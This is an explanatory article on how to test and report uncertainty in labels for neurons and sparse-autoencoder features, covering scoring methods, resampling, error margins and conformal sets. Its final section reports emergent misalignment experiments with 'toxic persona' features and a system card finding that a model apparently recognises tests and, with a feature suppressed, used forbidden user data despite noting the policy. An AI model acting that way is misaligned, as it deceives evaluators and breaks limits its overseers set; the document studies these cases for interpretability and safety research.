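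That test separates right labels from completely wrong ones, which is easier than separating rivals. On hidden neurons in ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.95 and INVERT, a method that chooses labels by AUROC, averaged 0.96. CLIP-Dissect scored higher on the other measure, 4.98 to 4.62, so the choice of score can change which method ranks first, as it changed the ranking of "dog" and "pet".

The design also favours narrow labels, because it tests whether the described concept activates the neuron but not whether anything else does. Pictures of dogs would activate the example neuron 42% of the time and pictures of pets 35% of the time, so "dog" would score higher than "pet". A single breed that activated it half the time would score higher than both. To compare "dog" with "pet", the generator should draw pets that aren't dogs.

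*LINE* uses generated images to search for labels as well as to test them:

1. It starts a scoreboard with ten ImageNet class names, five that score well for the neuron and five chosen at random.
2. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score.
4. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader label based on the top three, and the highest-scoring label overall wins.

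On average, the language model had proposed the winning label for 25% of neurons. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The scoreboard is also useful because it keeps every losing label and its score, including the runner-up. But if a neuron has several triggers, the search may explore only one of them. A scoreboard full of kinds of exercise doesn't rule out other triggers, because the search may never have tried them.

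The results also depend partly on the image generator. *CoSy* found that generated images tend to activate neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class. When the *LINE* researchers switched to a different generator from the one *CoSy* uses, their labels' *CoSy* scores fell, although the labels did equally well in a test on real images. A vague label such as "white areas" may also score badly because it is hard to draw. Specialised fields may have no suitable generator, which is why Bouanani and colleagues couldn't use this kind of test on skin images.

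### When a feature misses its own kind of text

If a text fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, the description may be wrong, or the feature may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, distinguish these possibilities by testing the feature without using a description. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and ask it to write 10 more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

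Researchers tested 2,061 features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They measured each feature's sensitivity, which is the share of texts resembling the feature's own examples that also activate it. Most features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 (about 6%) failed to activate on at least half of those texts, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

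A blind comparison suggests that the failures were not due to flaws in the generated texts. Human judges rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that had activated it. They considered only one of the 62 unrelated. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one fires instead. This might be why a "maths" feature misses texts about algebra. The feature for words beginning with "sta" that apparently doesn't fire on "state" may be another example. Sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These figures probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because Tian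 and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed up to 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

A feature's sensitivity, the rate at which close imitations of its real examples activate it, is a reference point for comparing descriptions. Suppose texts written from one description activate a feature 30% of the time and texts from its rival 35%. If the feature's sensitivity is 90%, both descriptions are probably poor and a third is worth looking for. If it is 35%, texts from the second description do as well as the imitations, and a better wording may not exist. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt for writing the imitations made them less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues think happened because some descriptions were too general.

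### Letting an agent design the tests

An AI agent can run a series of tests and use each result to choose the next. *SAGE* does this for SAE features with GPT-5 in every role. The agent reads the ten texts that activate a feature most and proposes several hypotheses. It then writes a text that should activate the feature if a hypothesis is true, and measures the feature's activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries a different text. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one description, which may name more than one trigger.

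For one feature in Qwen3-4B, the Neuronpedia-style label described English negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it responds to "can't". More top examples wouldn't have revealed the error, because they could all have contained "can't" and still fitted the broader label. The agent also tested a feature about locks in computer code with the sentence "He turned the lock on the door". The feature didn't activate, which ruled out a description that covers locks in general.

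The researchers tested 120 features, ten in each of four layers of three models. They had a language model write sentences from each description and counted how many activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest of its top ten examples. *SAGE* beat the baseline, which also used GPT-5, in all 12 layers. In the last layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate was 67%, against 12% for the baseline. In the same layer of Qwen3-4B, it was only 28%, against 9%. *SAGE*'s descriptions were only slightly better than the baseline's at predicting activations on existing text, with average correlations of 0.65 to 0.83, against 0.52 to 0.70. With ten features per layer, the results for single layers are rough.

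The main weakness is that a hypothesis can pass every test written from it and still be too narrow. If a feature responds to all pets and the hypothesis is "dogs", every sentence about dogs will activate it. A sentence about cats could reveal the error, but the agent has no reason to write one unless a rival hypothesis suggests it. The agent is prompted to propose hypotheses about what should leave the feature inactive, and a review step checks for gaps, but the agent must stop after three reviews. One part of the paper says the loop ends when a hypothesis is accepted, but another says it continues until every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out. The second rule is much safer. A stricter version would accept a hypothesis only after it had passed a test that its closest rival failed.

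An agent that keeps revising a description may also fit it too closely to its own test texts. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives agents the reverse task of finding the feature for a given concept, and guards against this problem by hiding a separate evaluation set from them. Agents can try up to 64 texts per request and revise their choice before submitting one feature. The evaluator then checks whether the concept activates that feature and whether changing the feature steers the model's output towards the concept.

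### Changing the feature and watching the output

Apart from that steering check, the tests described so far examine only what activates a feature. A causal test changes the feature's activation and measures the effect on the model's output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does this by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose a neuron's description is "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

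They tried such swaps on tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, changing many neurons at once. Except in the number tasks, swapping neurons chosen for their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much larger effects. So some neurons did influence the answers, but the descriptions did not reliably identify them.

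Swapping neurons gives weaker evidence about any single label. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron changed the answer, presumably because many neurons contribute to it. A label can therefore be accurate about when its neuron fires even if changing that neuron alone has no visible effect.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) generate descriptions of a feature from its effects on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's vector by the matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token, and lists the tokens whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list into a description.

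One test checks whether a description captures how a feature affects the model's output. Researchers amplify the feature while the model continues short prompts such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. They give a language model the description and the three sets of texts, and ask it to pick the set that matches. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on output tokens generally did better on this test, while descriptions based on activating text did better at predicting what activates the feature. Combining the two sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

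An input description and an output description of the same feature can differ and both be right, because a feature links certain inputs to certain effects. For example, one feature fires on text about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had each passed both tests. They judged that the two descriptions were similar in 41% of pairs, that the output description was more general in 23%, and that the two covered different aspects that made sense together in another 23%. They found no clear relation in the remaining 13%.

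A feature's input and output descriptions should therefore have separate labels. Using the feature to detect a topic requires the input description, while using it to change the model's behaviour requires the output description. Each kind can also have rival descriptions. "War" and "conflict" might both describe the business feature's effect, and both would easily pass a test in which the alternatives come from random features. A better test would check whether amplifying the feature also raises the probability of words such as "lawsuit" and "quarrel", which fit only "conflict".

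Amplification can push a feature far beyond its normal range, where its effects may differ from those in ordinary use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues try several strengths, matched across features by how much they change the model's predictions, but they still call the output test fairly noisy.

Output descriptions can also suggest inputs that the probing dataset lacks. The researchers took 1,850 SAE features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. They used the output tokens and descriptions to build about 1,600 prompts for each feature, and activated 576 of the features. A feature can therefore look dead only because the dataset lacks text that activates it. The result is weaker evidence of what these features mean, because 423 of the 576 fired on a prompt with just a start marker and one token, which is very unlike ordinary text.

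### Choosing which features to test

Most of these tests take too much computation to run on every feature. *SAGE* uses about 26,500 tokens per turn, so one turn for each of 16,384 features would take more than 430 million tokens, and each feature needs several turns. In *LINE*, drawing the pictures takes 88% of the computing time. Listing the output tokens that a feature promotes needs only one matrix multiplication, which makes it practical for whole SAEs.

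Tests that use only a few inputs per feature can cover many features, but they provide little evidence about any one of them. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests explanations of 1,000 visual SAE features by asking GPT-5.6-Terra which of two images activates a feature more. Some of the explanations include pictures reconstructed with the feature amplified or suppressed. The test uses 5,000 pairs in total, so it can compare the average scores of different kinds of explanation. But each feature gets only five pairs, so its score moves in steps of 20 percentage points, which is far too coarse to separate two similar descriptions.

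The larger tests make more sense for features that have close rival descriptions and whose labels someone intends to use. To compare two known rivals, a researcher can collect 100 texts that fit only the first description and 100 that fit only the second, then run them through the network once. This doesn't require an agent or a long search. Real texts are preferable where enough exist, because generated ones tend to repeat each other's wording. In Tian and colleagues' study, 28% of pairs of generated texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens, compared with 18% of pairs of real ones.

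## How should a label report its uncertainty?

Targeted tests take too many resources to run on most features, so most labels will remain somewhat uncertain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false positives in interpretability research, lists four sources of uncertainty: chance variation in the data, a poor fit from even the best explanation, several explanations that fit equally well, and a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. No single confidence figure covers all four. For example, a label's vote share from resampling reflects chance variation but doesn't show whether the word list contained a good label.

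| Form | What it measures | Extra cost | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up and margin | The gap between the two best scores on one dataset | Almost none for a fixed list; at least one more description for free text | A wide gap means that the label is right |
| Vote share | How often a label wins when the images, word list or explainer changes | Small for resampled images; a new run for each explainer | A stable label is an accurate one |
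| Prediction set | Which labels account for most of the votes | None beyond the votes | A set with 95% of the votes has a 95% chance of containing the right label |
| Significance test | Whether activations differ with and without the concept | Almost none | A tiny p-value means a close match |
| Error margin | How often inputs without the concept activate the neuron | New inputs for every label | It is the share of firings that are wrong |
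| No label | That no candidate met a stated standard | Fewer labelled neurons | The neuron is unimportant |

When a label has a runner-up, the margin between them is worth publishing, but both scores should appear beside it, because the margin alone doesn't show whether either label fits. Vote shares from different kinds of change should be reported separately. Suppose "dog" wins 65 of 100 resamples but loses with all three alternative word lists and both alternative explainers. Pooling the 105 runs would give "dog" 62% of the vote and hide its losses under every change other than resampling.

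### Merging synonyms and choosing broader terms

Prediction sets can get long. On ConvNeXt-Base, Yan and colleagues needed an average of seven labels to cover 90% of Network Dissection's votes. Some labels in a long set may be synonyms, which can split the vote and change the winner. Suppose the word list for the dog and pet neuron also contains "canine", and 100 resamples give 34 votes to "dog", 31 to "canine" and 35 to "pet". The published label would be "pet", although 65 resamples chose a word for dogs. Synonyms therefore need to be merged before the votes are counted.

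Researchers who study uncertainty in language models' answers already do this. Their measure, semantic entropy, has three steps, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out: sample several answers to a question, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers are spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. "It shows a dog" and "it shows a canine" pass this test. In the example every dog is a pet but not every pet is a dog, so "dog" and "pet" stay apart. The spread is

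H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, summed over all groups k

where pₖ can simply be the share of votes in group k, a variant that *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls cluster-assignment entropy. Merging "dog" with "canine" lowers the entropy from 1.58 bits to 0.93.

Grouping labels by the similarity of their embeddings is riskier. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers this way, using a threshold to set how broad each group can be. With a loose threshold, "dog", "pet" and "wolf" could end up in one group, which would hide their disagreement and make the label look more certain than it is.

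A graded measure avoids the choice between merging two labels and treating them as separate. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, kernel language entropy, which counts the directions in which one answer implies another. "Dog" and "canine" would get 2, "dog" and "pet" 1, and "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" 0. A split between "dog" and "pet" would then count as a milder disagreement than a split between unrelated labels, which seems right for neurons.

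Nobody seems to have applied semantic entropy to descriptions of neurons or features, though it would suit free-text explainers well. Anyone who does should publish the votes for every group as well as the largest group's share. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that entropy and the variety of answers tracked a question's ambiguity better than the largest group's share did.

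When the competing labels are narrow terms of the same kind, a broader term may cover them all. If the votes split between "spaniel" and "terrier", the obvious label is "dog". One could automate this with WordNet, a database that arranges words from narrow to broad, by trying broader terms until one covers, say, 90% of the votes. That term then needs scoring on the images like any other candidate, because it also covers things that received no votes. In WordNet, the nearest term above both "dog" and "cat" is "carnivore", which includes bears and weasels. It is better to use both words to label a neuron that responds to dogs and cats, and both names to label a feature that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles.

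Broader terms also tend to score worse. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presented INVERT, which chooses labels by AUROC and lets the user set the smallest share of images that a label must cover. With almost no minimum, one neuron's label named recreational vehicles and two kinds of truck, covered 0.3% of the images and had an AUROC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, the label became a formula covering public transport and most motor vehicles, and the AUROC fell to 0.82. Part of the narrower label's advantage comes from the score itself, since AUROC barely penalises a label for being too narrow.

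For the dog and pet neuron, using the broader label "pet" raises precision from 0.50 to 0.63. But it also hides that dogs activate the neuron almost twice as often as other pets do, so "pet" alone isn't a good way to report this tie.

### A significant label can still be the wrong one

INVERT includes a significance test. AUROC is a rescaled version of the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which compares the ranks of two groups of numbers, so a standard test can give the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the neuron's activations were unrelated to the concept. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels, which varied in breadth, all had p-values below 0.005. The test therefore distinguished the poor label from INVERT's labels but gave no reason to prefer any one of INVERT's labels over the rest.

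Large datasets make this weakness worse. In the example, "dog" and "pet" are both more than 40 standard errors from chance. A concept shown in 1,000 of the 10,000 images would be a poor label if the neuron fired on only 65 of them, but it would still pass at the usual 0.05 level because chance alone would produce 50.

The winning label is also chosen from many candidates, so it can score well by chance. Bykov and colleagues used a vocabulary of 1,473 concepts for ImageNet. If a neuron responded to none of them, about 74 would still pass a test at the 0.05 level. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates would fix the problem for one neuron, but screening a whole network also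 requires correcting for thousands of neurons. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for such screening among the contributions statisticians could still make.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparing results with those from a network with random weights, rather than with chance. This test is harder to pass because descriptions of features in random networks can also score well. It would help show whether the label reflects something the network learned.

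Neither correction helps when the right concept is missing. INVERT labelled one neuron in an ImageNet classifier "African chameleon", and the label was statistically significant. When Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. A p-value is useful for discarding labels with no support, but it shouldn't appear next to a label as a measure of confidence.

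### Error margins

Someone who sees a neuron fire may want to know how likely the input is to show the labelled concept. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tried to estimate this probability for the scene classifier they had earlier labelled by concept induction. For each label, they collected Google images of the concept and of other concepts, and measured how often each group activated the neuron. They call the rate for the other images the error margin.

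The neuron labelled "buffet" was active to some degree on 84% of buffet images and 33% of other images. Raising the threshold to 20% of the neuron's maximum activation reduced these false alarms to 12.4% of the other images, and raising it to 60% reduced them to 0.8%. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the neuron has detected a buffet when it passes the 20% threshold, and that this is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

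That conclusion doesn't follow. The 12.4% is the share of non-buffet images that activate the neuron, whereas the reader needs the share of activations that come from non-buffet images. The second figure depends on how common buffets are:

share of firings without the concept = (1 − π)e / [(1 − π)e + πh]

Here π is the share of inputs that show the concept, e is the error margin, and h is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. For "buffet" at the 20% level, h can be at most 0.84. If 1% of images show a buffet, at least 93% of the firings are false alarms. The example neuron fires on 250 of the 9,400 images without a dog. This gives "dog" an error margin of 2.7%, yet half of the images that activate the neuron show no dog.

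The margins also need to hold for new images. Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 images from ADE20K, after paying online workers to complete the annotations. In a longer follow-up, *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) report the results for 33 concepts at four thresholds and conclude that the margins generalise. At each of the two lower thresholds, the false-alarm rate fell for 28 of the 33 concepts. But at the highest threshold it rose for 18, and over all 132 comparisons it rose in 43. For "buffet" at the 20% level, it rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. For "crosswalk" at the 40% level, it rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues still count "crosswalk" as confirmed because its p-value was below 0.05, even though they had hypothesised that the rate would be lower on the new images.

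A label for a group of neurons may deserve more confidence than the same label on any one of them. For example, four neurons responded to skyscrapers. Among images without skyscrapers, 22% activated the first neuron above the 20% level, but only 0.9% activated all four above it. Requiring all four to respond also missed some skyscrapers, since 99% of skyscraper images activated the first neuron at least slightly and 81% activated all four.

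A label should report the measurements behind its error margin: how often the neuron or feature fires when the concept is present, how often it fires when the concept is absent, and what share of its firings show the concept in a stated collection of inputs. A user whose inputs contain the concept more or less often can then recalculate that share.

### Publishing no label

Some neurons shouldn't get a label. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the concept-induction procedure on another scene classifier. They confirmed the labels of 32 of its 64 neurons because at least 80% of new images of the labelled concept activated each neuron. But other images also activated these neurons, at rates from 23% for the neuron labelled "crosswalk" to 78% for the one labelled "fence".

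The 80% rule is too lenient, as neuron 28 shows. Its label was "cars", and 97.5% of car images activated it, but so did 73% of other images. On a separate batch, its activations were not significantly higher for cars than for other images (p = 0.27). Three of the 32 confirmed labels failed this second test, and dividing the 0.05 threshold by the 32 tests would remove three more, leaving 26 neurons with a label and 38 without.

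A reader who sees the label "cars" on neuron 28 would expect it to distinguish cars from other things, and it doesn't. That is a reason to withhold such labels, even if doing so leaves more than half of a network unlabeled. But if an entry is blank, people may take the neuron for noise and stop investigating it. An entry such as "no reliable label; responds to most images; best candidate 'cars'" avoids that and takes one line.

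### What would make a stated confidence calibrated?

A confidence figure is calibrated if labels given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Checking this requires neurons whose correct label is known. These are usually a classifier's output neurons, but researchers can also build small models with known concepts planted in them.

Even among output neurons, accuracy varies between networks. INVERT found the right class for 73% of the output neurons in ResNet18, 82% in GoogleNet and 87% in DenseNet161, with the same kind of images and the same 1,000 classes. Someone who calibrated INVERT's labels on DenseNet161 would be overconfident about ResNet18 by 14 percentage points on average. Hidden neurons differ from output neurons much more than these networks differ from one another.

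Conformal prediction is a general method for turning known cases into sets with a guaranteed hit rate. For neuron labels it could work like this:

1. Take 99 neurons with known labels. For each, record how far the right label's score fell below the winner's. If the right label won, the gap is zero.
2. Sort the 99 gaps and find the 90th smallest.
3. For a new neuron, publish every label whose score is within that gap of the winner's.

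If the new neuron is like a random draw from the same pool as the other 99, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The gap therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th gap, in which case the set contains the right label. If the 90th gap were 0.03 in IoU, the set for the example neuron would include "dog", "pet" and anything else that scored at least 0.264. Unlike Yan and colleagues' theorem for their bootstrap sets, this guarantee doesn't require the right label to lead by a fixed amount.

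*Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) gives exchangeability as the condition for the guarantee, meaning that the new case must be interchangeable with the old ones. Hidden neurons almost certainly violate this condition, because training pushes each output neuron towards one named class, while a hidden neuron may respond to several concepts or to one that has no name. CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of ResNet-50's output neurons correctly when its vocabulary was the class names. The gap would therefore be zero for about 95% of the known cases, so the 90th smallest gap would be zero and, barring exact ties, every set would contain only the winning label. Applied to hidden neurons, the method would attach "90% coverage" to the same single labels whose reliability is in doubt.

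The guarantee also holds only on average. *ConformalHDC* (2026) explains that coverage usually can't be guaranteed for each individual case, but that calibrating separately on the cases with each label gives a guarantee for that label. A classifier has only one output neuron per class, so doing this for neurons would mean pooling many networks or grouping labels into kinds such as animals and textures. Otherwise, a method could reach 90% coverage overall while doing well on animals and badly on textures.

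No one seems to have used conformal prediction to label neurons or features. The closest application is in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024), which builds sets of concepts for individual inputs. Exchangeability is easier to justify there because the inputs can come from one pool.

For hidden neurons, it makes more sense to calibrate predictions about firing than names. The rate in "fires on 22% of pets other than dogs" can be measured even if the neuron has no single right label. The 95% intervals for such rates are calibrated if they contain the rate in a large new sample about 95% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) takes a similar approach to claims about what happens when researchers alter a model's internals. Its method requires researchers to state which inputs and interventions a claim covers,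 and its confidence intervals remain valid even if researchers look at results as they arrive and use them to decide when to stop. An agent that tests a label until it is satisfied would need intervals with this property.

### The Stability Check and the reporting checklist

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues propose two tools for people who compare SAEs by their description scores. The Stability Check repeats the evaluation several times while changing one thing. They recommend starting with the random draw of texts, because it is the cheapest to repeat. The scores pass if they meet two conditions:

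- The intraclass correlation averages at least 0.5.
- The top-ranked features in different runs overlap at least twice as much as chance would produce. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either.

The first condition is demanding, and in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments none of the four scores met it across random draws in either model. The second is very lenient because it only requires top tens to overlap at twice the chance level. With 250 features, two random top tens share 0.4 features on average, so the threshold is about 0.8, and a ranking could replace nine of its top ten features on every draw and still pass. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition that doesn't establish validity. The overlap threshold should be much higher if anyone plans to use the selected features.

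The Minimum Reporting Checklist from van der Ben and colleagues has five entries: the corpus, with its size and subject matter; the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them; the number of independent draws; the explainer's name and version; and at least one measure of stability. These would fit in a few lines of any paper. The checklist omits the scorer, which van der Ben's team kept fixed, as well as the prompt, the candidate vocabulary and the runner-up. It also describes an evaluation of many features, so readers can't use it to judge how far to trust the label on one of them.

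### A record for one neuron

The record below does this for the dog and pet neuron. The whole example is invented, and a dagger marks figures and details added here.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Short name | Pets, especially dogs |
| Firing rates (95% intervals) | Dogs 42% (38–46%); other pets 22% (17–27%); other images 2.0% (1.8–2.3%) |
| What the firings show | 250 dogs, 65 other pets, 185 images without a pet |
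| Images | 10,000 photographs of homes and streets†, with 600 dogs and 300 other pets |
| Meaning of "fires" | Activation among the neuron's top 5% |
| Candidate vocabulary | 1,000 concepts†, with synonyms merged before scoring |
| Best labels by IoU | "dog" 0.294; "pet" 0.290; "sofa" 0.071† |
| Margin | 0.004 (95% interval −0.015 to 0.023, treating the pair as chosen in advance) |
| Other scores | Recall and AUROC favour "dog"; precision and correlation favour "pet" |
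| Resampled images | "dog" 65 votes, "pet" 35 |
| Second image collection | Fires on 40 of 100 dogs† and 1 of 5 other pets† |
| Longer word list | 200 dog breeds and wild animals added†; same top two† |
| Explainer | Not varied, because no language model wrote the label |
| Settled | Neither "dog" nor "pet" is a complete description. Sofas matter only because pets sit on them: the neuron fires on 6 of 260 sofas without a pet† |
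| Undecided | Which other pets activate the neuron; what the 185 images without a pet have in common; whether the neuron affects the model's output |

The firing rates support a more accurate phrase than the short name "dog", even though "dog" has the highest IoU. The votes show only that IoU can't be used to choose between two incomplete descriptions. The second image collection confirms the response to dogs but can't test the response to other pets, because one firing in five is compatible with any rate from about 4% to 62%.

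Most of these entries need no new experiments. The counts, the runner-up, the other scores and the check on sofas all come from activations that the labelling procedure has already recorded. A free-text label would also need entries for the explainer, the prompt and the scorer, and its vote counts would come from repeated descriptions grouped by meaning.

### Will anyone read it?

People who browse thousands of features want short names, and many will ignore everything else. There is no direct evidence on how people read uncertain neuron labels. ConceptLens, a demonstration tool from Dalal and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, lists the concepts detected in a picture with an error margin beside each. They say this lets users gauge how confident the network is, but they report no test of whether users understand the percentages. The researchers themselves misread the error margin as the share of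 detections that are wrong, so users probably will too. "250 of 500 firings show a dog" is harder to misread in this way than "error margin 2.7%".

The same article reports a study of how people judge lists of concepts, though the lists included no measure of uncertainty. About 300 online participants saw two sets of images and chose which of two seven-concept lists better described the difference. They preferred lists written by people to GPT-4's in 69% of choices. GPT-4 sometimes included irrelevant concepts, such as "public transport" for a comparison of beauty salons with forest paths, and Dalal and colleagues suggest that asking for fewer concepts might help. Requiring a fixed number of rivals for every label could cause the same padding, so it is better to list only rivals that fit nearly as well as the label.

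The order in which a tool presents extra information also matters, even for specialists. A DECODE expert found this after reading the consensus before the examples.

None of this justifies publishing only the winning label. "Pets, especially dogs" is just two words longer than "dog", and it gives the most important qualification to someone who reads nothing else. The remaining entries can go behind a link, where software can use them even if few people read them. For example, a search for features that respond to pets could also match runner-up labels, and a filter could hide labels that win fewer than half of the resamples.

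An experiment could test whether the longer name helps. One group of users would see only winning labels, and another would see short names with their close rivals. Both groups would predict which new inputs activate each neuron and state how sure they are. If the second group's predictions were no more accurate and no better calibrated, the extra words would be hard to justify for everyday browsing.

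## What should a safety decision require of a label?

A wrong label on a feature wastes a few minutes for someone who is only browsing. It can do much more harm when an AI company uses features to find out why a model misbehaves, to monitor a model during training, or to assess it before release. Companies have done all three since 2025 and described the work in research papers and in system cards, the reports they publish with new models.

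### Testing first and labelling afterwards

The best-documented case concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or false health advice, makes it malicious on unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change in OpenAI's GPT-4o:

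1. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after the bad training. From an SAE with 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most.
2. They amplified each of the 1,000 in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
3. They suppressed those ten in the misaligned models, which reduced the misalignment.
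4. Only then did they label the ten, by reading the texts that activated each feature most and by having OpenAI's o3 model describe them.

They named the strongest feature "toxic persona". It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Amplifying it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. These results would be just as useful if the feature had a number instead of a name.

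In its public summary of the work, OpenAI calls the "toxic" feature a "misaligned persona" feature, a term that the paper uses for a whole group of features. The new name replaces a description of the texts that activate the feature with a conclusion from the experiments.

Some of the other nine labels give no hint of danger, such as "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". A later case is more striking. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad ones. For one answer, the estimate is

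δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

The formula does not depend on a label. In it, a is the model's activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's decoder vector, and g is the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in the activations would make the answer less likely. A large positive δ means the feature was unusually active and made the answer more likely.

The feature that came first also had the strongest effect when amplified, increasing misalignment by 53%. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the feature as long-form political argumentation. It described the answers produced by amplifying the feature as provocative, aggressive and incendiary, so the researchers called the feature "provocative". Both descriptions may be right, since one covers inputs and the other outputs. But an auditor with only the first description would probably have labelled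 the feature political.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature that was similarly renamed. On web documents, the feature appeared to represent "explanatory content". In chats, it was the most active of all features on the marker that opens an assistant's message, and amplifying it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. It was renamed the "assistant persona" feature. The first interpretation is still possible, though. When the model answered the same questions as an assistant and as a user, eight other features distinguished the two roles better, so this one might represent a clear, practical tone that assistants happen to use.

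Other groups have tested the persona account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, amplified single features in four open-weight models and got misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether such directions represent a character or, as the most obvious rival account holds, a writing style. It also compares each effect with that of matched random directions, because a large enough disturbance of any kind can change a model's behaviour.

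### Features in system cards

The argument in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, depends more on labels. The researchers compared an early training snapshot with the final model on scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct. The features whose activation increased most included "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". An automated pipeline labelled most features, but people rewrote these four labels. Anthropic took the four features as signs that the model recognises when someone is testing it. None of the labels mentions tests, so this conclusion is an interpretation of labels that are themselves interpretations of the features.

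Experiments support part of it. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved more. When they suppressed "fake or suspicious content", the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", while writing that this violated the policy. But the four features only weakly predicted misconduct in ordinary runs of an earlier snapshot.

The feature might instead represent suspicion in general, including suspicion of real fraud, and this rival description would matter for the release decision. If the feature represents only the recognition of tests, the model may behave worse in real use, where nothing activates it. If it represents general suspicion, a real attempt at fraud might activate it too, and the tests would be less misleading. Suppressing the feature can't distinguish these descriptions, because misconduct would increase under either one. Comparing the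 feature's activation on records of real fraud and on harmless staged scenarios would help.

Anthropic also reported that the comparison "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", but warned that the experiments were far from airtight. This conclusion depends heavily on labels. On one set of scenarios, the ten features that had increased most included two that were automatically labelled "word fragments and partial tokens" and "colons after JSON field names in schemas". These labels may be correct, but a concealment feature with a label like these would have been missed.

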